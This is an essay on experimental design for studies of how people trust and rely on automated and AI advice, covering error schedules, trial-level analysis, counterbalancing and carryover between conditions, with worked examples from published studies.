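These differences add variation to trust and reliance, which makes other effects harder to detect. In small experiments, they can also favour one condition by chance. With 20 people per group, six people in one group and two in the other could easily have an error on trial 1.

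*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem with a yoked design. Its 193 participants chose vehicles for 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable and gave more or less detailed explanations. The researchers grouped participants in fours, one from each condition, and gave each group its own random order of missions, so every condition had the same collection of orders.

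The two reliability conditions also shared 90 identical missions, and another 20 differed only in how the aid performed. The other 10 were unique to each condition, to keep the difficulty equal. When Gegoff and colleagues analysed only the 90 identical missions, they found the same effects or stronger ones. Participants therefore responded differently to identical advice depending on how the aid performed on the other missions, or on what the researchers had told them about it.

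Researchers could instead give the aid a 20% chance of error on every trial, whatever happened before. Nobody could then predict the next error from the earlier ones. But only 22% of participants would get exactly four errors in 20 trials, and about 1% would get none.

If the aid is always wrong on the same cases, randomising their order doesn't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the cases. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results* by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), 56 students steered a ship through 40 scenarios in random order with a collision-avoidance aid. For realism, the researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems. It was wrong on 5 of 12 hard scenarios, 3 of 11 moderate ones and none of 9 easy ones. The remaining eight required no turn. Students followed the aid 81% of the time on easy scenarios and 73% on moderate ones. They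 may have trusted the aid less on harder problems, or spotted some of the wrong advice.

### Randomising within limits

Researchers can keep some randomness while ruling out the schedules they don't want. The table shows how different limits affect the 20-trial example.

| Rule for placing four errors | Possible schedules | Error on trial 1 | No errors in first five trials | At least two adjacent errors |
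|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4,845 | 20% | 28% | 51% |
| One error in each block of five | 625 | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| One error in each block, none adjacent | 551 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| First five trials correct, then no limits | 1,365 | 0% | 100% | 64% |

Experimenters often start by fixing the number of errors per block. With one error in every block of five trials, all participants experience the same reliability in each quarter of the session. But participants may learn the pattern. They would then know that once the aid has made its error, it will be correct for the rest of the block. If it hasn't yet made one, the chance of an error rises from 20% on the first trial of the block to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%.

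People may not pick up such patterns easily. The ship-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues also fixed the number of errors per block, and students typically became less confident in the aid after an error, not more. Strickland and colleagues tested a model in which people could learn such patterns by recalling what followed similar sequences of successes and failures. It wasn't the best overall model in any of the eight conditions.

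Larger blocks make the pattern harder to learn, as does varying the number of errors per block. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) varied the number in part of a forecasting experiment with two AI advisors. This part had three groups of four rounds. One advisor gave advice designed to counteract the other's in one round of the first group and in two rounds of each later group. The researchers shuffled the rounds within each group.

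A second step is to forbid adjacent errors, which removes accidental clusters. Researchers then can't study how people respond to two errors in a row, and the advice is always correct on the trial after an error. Combining this rule with blocks also makes errors less likely at the boundaries between blocks. In the example, the chance of an error is 21% on trial 1 but 17% on trial 5.

Some researchers also keep the opening trials free of errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, with 20 tasks in each condition. The AI was wrong on four tasks, but always right on the first five so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. Researchers can't measure the effect of an early error with this design. It also pushes the errors closer together. The AI was 80% reliable over the 20 tasks but only 73% over the last 15. If four errors fall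 at random in 15 trials, the chance that at least two are adjacent is 64%.

Researchers can prepare several scripts and assign equal numbers of people to each, instead of drawing a new schedule for each participant. They can then check every script in advance and compare people who saw the same cases in different orders. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) used the same images in every group for this reason. Using more scripts makes the results depend less on any one of them, but leaves fewer participants to measure the effect of each.

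The last step is to rotate cases through correct and wrong advice. Suppose researchers divide 20 cases into five sets of four and prepare five versions of the experiment. The aid is wrong on the first set in version 1, on the second set in version 2, and so on. Each case then comes with wrong advice for a fifth of participants and correct advice for the rest. If the researchers also vary the order of the cases, neither the difficulty of a case nor its position can explain the average difference in how participants respond to correct and wrong advice.

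In *AI Knows Best?*, the cases on which the AI was wrong were also harder for tutors. In the control condition, without any advice, tutors misjudged 52% of these cases, but only 25% of those on which the AI was right. When tutors saw the AI's wrong judgements, without explanations, they misjudged 66% of the cases on which it was wrong. Most of those mistakes might therefore have happened without the AI.

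Rotating the errors across cases requires convincing wrong advice for all 20 cases instead of four. It also makes the aid less realistic if real errors occur mostly on hard cases, which is why Pharmer and colleagues linked errors to case difficulty.

### Practice trials and instructions

Participants begin learning about an aid during practice, so practice trials are part of the error schedule even if researchers don't analyse them. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, for example, the suggestions for all ten training mammograms were correct.

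Suppose a participant starts with a belief of 0.70 and then sees ten correct answers during practice. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the belief rises to 0.90. Under the beta-binomial rule, starting from Beta(7, 3), it rises to 0.85. After 20 more trials, including four errors, the belief is still higher than it would have been without practice, by about 2 percentage points under the delta rule and 6 under the beta-binomial rule.

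If the aid makes its first mistake during practice, researchers can no longer measure how people respond to a first mistake in the main session. Gegoff and colleagues gave participants 20 practice missions without the aid so they could learn the task before forming an opinion of the advice.

A statement such as "this aid is 90% reliable" also changes people's starting belief, but researchers can't tell from the wording how firmly people will hold that belief. If people treat the statement as equivalent to ten earlier trials, a Beta(9, 1) prior, their estimate of the aid's reliability after 16 correct answers and four errors is 0.83. If they treat it as equivalent to 100 trials, a Beta(90, 10) prior, their estimate is 0.88. Researchers can at least measure the starting belief by asking people to estimate the aid's reliability before the first trial.

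Even vague statements about errors can affect how people respond to automated advice. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduced how far people adopted an AI's biases. Gegoff and colleagues told one group that errors might be "relatively common" and the other that the aid was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Trust was higher in the second group (3.1 against 2.3 on a five-point scale), but part of that difference could be due to the instructions.

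Researchers can also try to keep expectations out of the experiment. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), participants received no feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy. The researchers called its output "suggestions" and stressed that these could be wrong.

### Analysing individual trials

Averaging each participant's acceptance over a session discards the order of events. A model of individual trials keeps it. One suitable model is

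log-odds of acceptance = b0 + b1 × wrong + b2 × position + b3 × errors so far + b4 × recency + participant effect + case effect.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of accepting the advice divided by the chance of rejecting it. "Wrong" is 1 if the current advice is wrong and 0 otherwise. "Position" is the trial number, and its coefficient captures gradual changes such as practice or tiredness. "Errors so far" counts the errors before the current trial. If its coefficient, b3, is −0.3, someone who would accept the advice 80% of the time before any errors would accept it 75% of the time after one and 55% after four, other things being equal.

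Researchers can code "recency" as 1/k, where k is the number of trials since the last error (1 on the trial immediately after it, 2 on the next and so on). Before the first error, k is undefined, so they can set recency to 0. If b4 is negative, people accept less advice just after an error and then recover.

The participant and case effects are random, to allow for some people being more accepting and some advice being more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical advice, compared models with and without these effects and found that both were needed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged whether used cars were overpriced. The cars differed greatly in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.93 in the log-odds of a correct decision. If people judged a typical car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right about 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation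 harder and 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier. Part of this variation reflects whether the AI was right about the car, which was the same for everyone who saw it.

The almost-zero variation between participants estimated in that experiment is not a reason to leave out participant effects, because the model predicted whether decisions were correct, not whether participants accepted the advice. Someone who always follows the AI gains accuracy when the advice is correct and loses it when the advice is wrong, so people can differ greatly in reliance while having similar accuracy.

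If every participant gets the same fixed script, researchers can't separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of trial position. If the errors fall on trials 5, 10, 15 and 20, everyone has seen two by trial 12, so there are no data on how people would behave on that trial after none or four. If acceptance of the advice falls during the session, the cause could be the errors or tiredness. A model that assumes tiredness grows in a straight line may still produce separate estimates, because errors accumulate in steps. But trial number and the count of earlier errors have a correlation of 0.97, so the estimates depend almost entirely on that assumption. A model that allows each trial number its own effect can't separate the two at all.

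A second script, with errors on trials 1 to 4, partly solves the problem by letting researchers compare, on trial 12, people who have seen two errors with people who have seen four. However, the first group saw its last error two trials earlier and the second group eight trials earlier, so the number of errors and their recency still vary together. Researchers need more scripts, or random placement within limits, to separate the two.

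Random effects for cases can't replace rotation either. Choudhury and colleagues included them for their 42 fictional patients, along with participant effects and position, but each patient came with only correct or only wrong advice. The model allows for chance differences between patients, but it can't correct for a systematic difference between patients paired with correct advice and those paired with wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues therefore describe the lower trust in wrong recommendations as an association, not an effect of their being wrong.

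### A schedule with only two orders

Anthis and colleagues had participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams in one of only two orders, easy to hard or hard to easy, so that the pattern of errors would be easier to detect. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, with one simple and one more complex version of each size. The errors therefore clustered at one end of the session. For example, three errors would fall at about trials 1 to 3 or 8 to 10.

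The design separates the effect of difficulty from that of position, because both easy and hard errors came early for some participants and late for others. When participants later bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents, they offered an average of 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

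Anthis and colleagues have shared their data, so other researchers could test whether early or late errors reduced bids more. They would compare people who saw errors early (easy errors in the easy-first order or hard errors in the hard-first order) with everyone else. Both groups would include both kinds of error and both orders. The comparison might underestimate the effect of timing, because participants saw a summary of the tool's performance, such as its percentage of errors, before they bid. It also couldn't show whether clustering matters, since nobody saw several errors spread out. Anthis and colleagues suggest distributing errors at random in future work, and expect that a less obvious pattern would reduce reliance.

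### What to report

A reliability figure is ambiguous unless researchers say what they counted. The first of Pharmer and colleagues' aids was 87.5% reliable on the scenarios that required a turn and 90% reliable across all 40. The AI in the augmented-reality experiment had an average accuracy of 75%, but only because the researchers gave half credit for second-rate suggestions. It recommended the best target on five trials out of eight, or 62.5%. Gegoff and colleagues counted their aid as unreliable whenever its information was inaccurate, even if it recommended the right vehicle.

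To let others rebuild the schedule, a report should state:

- the trial number of every error in each script, including practice trials
- the rules for any random placement, including block sizes, limits on adjacent errors and whether each participant received a new schedule
- which case appeared on each trial, and whether the aid was ever right on the cases it got wrong
- the type and severity of each error
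- the exact words participants read or heard about the aid's reliability
- what feedback participants received, and whether it came before or after they rated their trust

For fixed scripts, a diagram is often enough to show where the errors fell. Choudhury and colleagues published one that marks every recommendation in both scripts as right or wrong. With random schedules, researchers need to share a data file with one row per participant per trial, in the order the trials occurred.

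## Whether counterbalancing makes comparisons between conditions fair

Even when researchers randomise where errors fall within a block, they still have to decide which block comes first. To compare two aids, they can give each participant only one (a between-person design) or both in turn (a within-person design). In a within-person design, participants may apply what they learned from the first aid to the second, which is a form of carryover. The usual precaution is counterbalancing, in which half the participants use aid A first and half use aid B first. This removes the effects of practice and tiredness from the comparison, but it removes carryover only if each aid affects the other equally. When the aids differ in reliability, ordinary learning makes equal carryover unlikely.

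### The case for testing everyone in every condition

People differ greatly in how readily they accept advice, so in a between-person design one group may happen to contain more trusting people than the other. Within-person designs avoid this problem because researchers compare each participant with themselves.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, reviewed 83 medical trials that gave patients two or more treatments in turn. They note that such a trial can in theory be as precise as one with separate groups while using half as many people, because everyone provides a result for both treatments. It can use even fewer because results from the same person usually vary less than results from different people.

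*Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) gives formulas for the precision of within-person and separate-group designs. Suppose that overreliance has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people, and that each person's score also has a standard deviation of 20 points from block to block. (With only six errors in a block, chance alone would cause about that much variation between blocks.) A within-person design with 40 people then estimates the difference between two aids with a standard error of 4.5 points. Separate groups would need 160 people in total to be as precise.

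The argument against counterbalancing is that using one aid may change how a participant responds to the next. A drug's effects usually wear off, but Li and colleagues warn against this design when a treatment has permanent effects, as a vaccine does. Learning that an aid makes mistakes may also have a permanent effect. Comparing reactions to two kinds of first failure always requires separate groups, because each person can have only one first failure.

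### What a fixed order confounds

If everyone uses the aids in the same order, researchers can't separate the effect of the aid from the effect of time. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* gives the example of headache patients who all take drug A first and drug B later. A change in the weather could then explain any difference between the drugs. In experiments on automated advice, practice and tiredness cause the same problem.

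*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used a fixed order to study a gene that affects dopamine levels. The study compared 50 people whose gene variants lead to low activity of the enzyme it encodes with 50 whose variants lead to high activity. In a simulated military task, participants had ten seconds to choose which enemy unit to engage and with which friendly unit. Everyone worked first without an aid, then with an aid that was always right, and finally with one that was right 80% of the time. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

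| Block | Trials | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 50 | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time | 200 | 89.9% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 11 points when participants received the perfect aid, but by then they also had 50 more trials of practice. Accuracy then fell by about 5 points with the less reliable aid. Tiredness could have contributed to that fall, or further practice could have made it smaller. The aid also made its first error only after at least 50 correct recommendations, so the last block shows how people use an imperfect aid just after using a perfect one.

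The fixed order is less of a problem for the study's main comparison, because both genetic groups went through the same sequence. People with low enzyme activity made more accurate decisions than the other group when the aid was wrong, and practice can't explain that unless the groups learned at different rates. But this difference might not be the same among people who hadn't used a perfect aid first.

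Practice can have a large effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images for underwater mines in two blocks without an aid and two with one. Without an aid, they were right on 70% of trials in the first block and 84% in the second. With an aid, they were right on 81% or 82%, depending on how often it gave false alarms. The aid would have seemed to improve accuracy by more than 10 percentage points if the researchers had included only the first unaided block, but it seemed to reduce accuracy slightly compared with the second.

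Reliance can also drift over a session. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people worked on seven video tasks and chose how much to delegate to an AI. With each task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22, which would more than triple them between the first task and the seventh. Trust showed no such trend. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.45), and the researchers can't say whether learning, comfort with the AI or tiredness caused the rise. But if everyone had used one aid for the early tasks and another for the later ones, the drift would have looked like a difference between the aids.

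A fixed order makes sense when the sequence is the subject of the experiment, as when Rieger and colleagues tested whether trust recovers after a period of mistakes.

### What counterbalancing removes

Knocton and colleagues varied the order of their two aids between participants, so practice could not favour either aid. Each aid made 17 errors in 100 trials, but one gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the other gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. People who didn't know the false alarm rates reported mines more readily when using the aid that gave more false alarms. Trust in the two aids didn't differ significantly.

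That trust result could mean that people mind false alarms no more than misses, or that they carried their opinion of the first aid over to the second. Participants knew that both aids were settings of the same system, which makes carryover plausible. The published analyses don't include the order of the aids, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

Algebra can show when counterbalancing works. Let τA and τB be the average scores with each aid when participants use it first. Let π be the change in score from the first block to the second due to practice or tiredness, regardless of the aid used. Let λA and λB be the effects of having used A and B, respectively, on the next block's score.

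| Order | First block | Second block | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | τA | τB + π + λA | τA − τB − π − λA |
| B then A | τB | τA + π + λB | τA − τB + π + λB |

With equal numbers of people in each order, the estimated difference between the aids is the average of the last column:

estimate = (τA − τB) − (λA − λB)/2

Kabaila and Giri's model leads to the same formula. The practice effect π cancels out because it favours B in one order and A in the other. Carryover cancels out only if λA equals λB.

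The online tutorial *Carryover Effects* illustrates equal carryover with two conditions that score 8 and 5 when they come first and 10 and 7 when they come second. Each gains 2 points from coming second, so the averages are 9 and 6, and the difference is still 3. A companion page, *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, suggests that carryover is likely to be equal when people read colour names in one condition and name colours in the other. Practice may improve their performance or boredom may worsen it, but probably by a similar amount in either order.

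Suppose true overreliance is 50% with aid A and 40% with aid B. Aid B displays its uncertainty, and people who use it first learn to question advice, which lowers their later overreliance with A by 8 percentage points. Using A first does not affect later behaviour with B, and there is no practice effect.

| Order | Overreliance with A | Overreliance with B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
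| B then A | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| Average | 46% | 40% | 6 points |

Here λA is 0 and λB is −8, so the formula gives 10 − (0 + 8)/2 = 6 points. Testing more people wouldn't help, because the estimate would just get closer to 6. If using B lowered later overreliance with A by 20 points instead of 8, the aids would appear identical. With a larger effect, A would appear to cause less overreliance than B.

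Researchers can help readers check for this problem by reporting all four averages instead of two. In the example, readers would see that order affected overreliance with A but not with B.

### Why carryover is often asymmetric

The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned from the 1960s on that transfer between conditions can be asymmetric even in balanced experiments. According to Greenwald (1976), Poulton later warned against within-person designs more generally, because exposure to other treatments provides a context that can change how people respond to each one. Greenwald thought such warnings should be softened but not abandoned.

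Poulton's concern applies strongly to aids that differ in reliability, because people should learn to trust them to different degrees. Suppose aid A is right 90% of the time and aid B 60% of the time. Participants use each aid for 20 trials. They start with a belief of 0.70 that the advice is right and update it by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. If they treat the second aid as a continuation of the first, they start the second block with a belief of about 0.88 after using A and 0.61 after using B. The table shows their average belief before each piece of advice.

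| | Used first | Used second |
|---|---|---|
| Aid A (90% reliable) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Aid B (60% reliable) | 0.64 | 0.72 |

For the aid people use first, belief differs by 17 percentage points between A and B. The counterbalanced estimate is 11 points, because using A first makes people think better of B, and using B first makes them think worse of A. A within-person experiment would therefore underestimate the effect of reliability by about a third.

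Carryover can also exaggerate a difference. If people compare the two aids, a mediocre aid may look worse after an excellent one than it would alone. Researchers therefore can't assume that a counterbalanced estimate is conservative.

### Latin squares and Williams designs

Four conditions have 24 possible orders, and six have 720, so researchers often use only some of them. A Latin square uses as many orders as there are conditions and puts each condition in each position once. The simplest for four conditions is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In this square, B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never immediately after C or D, so any effect of using A on the next block falls on B.

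Williams (1949) described a way to avoid this problem in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. The following square is an example.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition still appears once in each position, but it also comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. If the number of conditions is even, the design takes as many orders as there are conditions. If the number is odd, it takes twice as many, so three conditions require all six possible orders.

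A Williams design leaves carryover in the condition averages. Suppose that using D lowers overreliance in the next block by 8 points, and the other conditions have no carryover. A, B and C each follow D in one order out of four, so their averages are 2 points too low. D never follows itself, so its average is correct. Comparisons among A, B and C are therefore fair, but each looks 2 points better than it should when compared with D.

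Williams wanted to let researchers estimate carryover and adjust for it, which they can do by adding a term for the preceding condition to their statistical model. The usual adjustment assumes that a condition's effect carries over only to the next block and is the same whichever condition follows.

People who learn about aids may break all three assumptions. A shocking error in condition D could make participants wary for the rest of the session, not just for the next block. Each other condition comes somewhere after D in two of the four orders, so an 8-point drop in every later block would make its average 4 points too low. A term for the preceding condition would capture only part of this drop.

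Carryover can also depend on which condition comes next. Using a reliable aid might increase people's trust in a poor one but not affect their trust in another reliable one. The square above can't isolate such effects. In block 2, for example, B always follows A, so researchers can't tell whether unusual results for B in that block come from having used A or from B's position in the session.

### Why testing for carryover first is misleading

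In a two-stage procedure that dates back to work by Grizzle in 1965, researchers first test whether carryover differs between two aids. They then use both blocks if the test finds no difference, and only the first block if it finds one. According to Kabaila and Giri, Freeman showed in 1989 that this procedure can produce confidence intervals that contain the true value far less often than they should.

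The test often misses carryover. It compares participants' total scores over both blocks between the two orders. The totals are τA + τB + π + λA for people who used A first and τA + τB + π + λB for people who used B first, so they differ by λA − λB. But this comparison is between different people, so it includes the variation between people that the within-person design was meant to remove. With 40 people and the standard deviations assumed earlier, a test at the 10% significance level would detect the 8-point carryover from aid B only about 14% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need more than 900 people.

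The procedure also causes problems when there is no carryover. By chance, people who use A first may have unusually high scores in the first block. This raises their combined scores, so the test may wrongly indicate carryover. The researchers then discard the second block and base their estimate on the same unusual first-block scores. If the aids are identical, an analysis of the first block should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Among experiments in which the test has wrongly indicated carryover, that rate would be about 37%, given the same standard deviations and a large sample. Across all experiments, the procedure's false positive rate would be about 8%.

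Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complained that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper, and used a simple simulation to show why they should stop.

Kabaila and Giri developed a 95% confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about carryover without this flaw. It uses both blocks when there is little sign of carryover and only the first block when the signs are strong. But they found that separate groups would often give shorter intervals. With the same total number of measurements and a limit on how wide the new interval could become, this was true whenever the variance between people was less than about 11.6 times the variance within them. Separate groups would need twice as many people, since each person provides only one measurement, so the within-person design could still be preferable if participants are hard to recruit.

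### Carryover from one task to another

How much this matters depends on how much people carry over. The most direct evidence comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which collected the ratings that *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed. Between them, the 240 participants did the three tasks in all six possible orders. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to answer correctly.

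People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. For example, if the average belief was 45% at the end of the grammar task and 80% at the end of the image task, people who went from the image task to travel planning would start with a belief about 10 points higher than people who came from the grammar task.

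Some of this correlation could arise because certain people rate everything highly. The 3-point estimate, unlike the 4-point one, makes some allowance for such stable differences. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When Biswas and colleagues left participants' previous beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted participants' starting beliefs for the next. Experience with one task therefore seems to have affected expectations about another.

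Biswas and colleagues describe this carryover as irrational, since a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. But participants were using a single AI, so they had some reason to think that if it failed at grammar, it might also be bad at planning. Rational or not, such carryover distorts a comparison between tasks.

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that an AI's performance on one task can affect reliance on another even when people do both at once. They asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a helpful rule for one crop but had to work out the other themselves. During training, they saw the AI's predictions and errors. They then completed ten rounds, each time deciding separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction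 or the AI's.

For each crop, Erlei and colleagues compared people whose AI made the best possible predictions for both crops with people whose AI was equally good at that crop but made large errors on the other. They did this in two environments, one where the crops' needs varied randomly by a small amount every round and one where they varied rarely but by a lot. The table shows how often people delegated.

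| Crop | Random variation | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 points in both environments. Errors on the easy crop had no significant effect on delegation of the hard crop in one environment and increased it by 11 points in the other, which surprised the researchers. The same AI handled both crops, and the tasks were very similar, so the effects might be smaller for less similar tasks.

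People judged the AI's work on one crop partly by its work on the other, which is close to Poulton's point about context. Participants did both tasks in every round, so this isn't carryover in the strict sense, and counterbalancing couldn't have removed it. The effect also changed direction, so researchers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

Poor performance by one system may also affect reliance on others. Biswas and colleagues cite a finding by Richardson and colleagues that people were less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after using one that performed poorly.

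### Experiments that found little carryover

Other researchers have looked for lasting order effects and found little. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether the order in which people see an AI's strengths and weaknesses affects their later reliance on it. Their 234 participants first judged whether ten hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was right on eight of them. Most participants then looked for faults in the AI's advice and explanations for eight other reviews and learned which advice was wrong. They saw the AI's strengths first, its weaknesses first or a random mixture. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged ten more reviews.

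He and colleagues found no significant differences in reliance between the four groups. The switch rate fell from 39% to 29% among people who saw the bad work first, compared with a fall from 34% to 28% across all three groups that did the exercise. They suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have reduced reliance, but there is little evidence for this because the two orders did not differ significantly. They also see partial support for an order effect in the number of people who reached at least 80% accuracy afterwards without simply accepting all the advice. Of the 60 people who saw the good work first, 14 did so, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw the bad work first, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

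The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. The exercise was also short, with only four wrong pieces of advice, so the result is weak evidence about carryover from a long block with an unreliable aid.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* reports two larger experiments, one on order effects within a session and the other on order effects between sessions. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a person's face, and they had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the AI's box that overlapped with the participant's final box.

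In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and the AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Order had a clear effect only on agreement with wrong boxes in difficult photographs, which averaged 19% when the AI improved and 24% in the other two groups. Ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical across the groups (3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale).

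The researchers interpret the 5-point difference as a small primacy effect, but ordinary learning could also produce it. When the AI improved, 12 of its 16 wrong boxes came in the first half, before participants had seen much good work. Nourani and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between students who saw an AI's weaknesses first and those who saw its strengths first.

The second experiment tested carryover directly. In the first session, 354 people saw 40 photographs with an AI that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. After waiting five seconds and reading that the AI was being updated, everyone completed an identical second session with an AI that was 60% accurate. Agreement in that session was 63%, 62% and 61% respectively, and neither agreement nor trust ratings differed significantly between the groups. The first session had a significant but tiny effect on how accurately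 people placed the boxes. When the AI's box was wrong, accuracy was 68% among people whose AI had seemed to improve and 70% among those whose AI had seemed to get worse.

This is good evidence that carryover can be very small, even after a large difference in reliability. People may have disregarded the first session because they thought the AI had changed. Or they may never have relied on the AI much, because they could often see for themselves whether a box surrounded a face. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment without mentioning an update.

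### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy for carryover is to analyse only the first block, when nobody has yet used another aid. Researchers have to decide this in advance, because deciding after a test for carryover brings back the problem that Freeman identified. Using only the first block also makes the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with 40 people, the standard error rises from 4.5 points to 8.9.

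With a small sample, that loss can outweigh the benefit. In the overreliance example, the counterbalanced estimate is off by 4 points on average, but it varies less between experiments than the estimate from the first block alone. With 40 people, its typical error (the root mean square error) is 6.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the first block alone. With 150 people, the two methods are about equally accurate. With 400, the typical error is 4.2 points using both blocks and 2.8 using only the first. The case for avoiding carryover therefore gets stronger as the sample grows.

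If researchers intend to analyse only the first block, they might as well give each person one aid. Separate groups save participants' time and leave more trials for the aid each person uses. A second block is still useful for studying carryover itself, or for reporting both estimates so that readers can compare them. Only 19% of the medical trials that Li and colleagues reviewed reported first-period results separately.

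Medical researchers often leave a break between treatments so that the first can wear off. Li and colleagues found such a break in 41% of trials, and an explanation of why none was needed in another 16%. Breaks should help with tiredness in experiments on automated advice, but people can remember a bad aid for a long time. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' week-long experiment, people still asked for help less often after two bad sessions.

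Researchers can also present the aids as different systems, with different names, designs and descriptions. The experiment with the supposed update suggests that this could work well, but Richardson and colleagues' results suggest that it may not work completely. It also doesn't suit studies of how people respond when a familiar aid changes its behaviour, because participants have to believe that it is the same aid.

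Researchers can check whether a remedy has worked by asking people how reliable they expect the second aid to be before it gives any advice, as Biswas and colleagues did before each task. If people expect more after using a good aid than after using a bad one, their experience with the first aid has carried over. Similar expectations would be reassuring but not conclusive, because habits, such as checking every piece of advice, can carry over without changing what people expect of the new aid.
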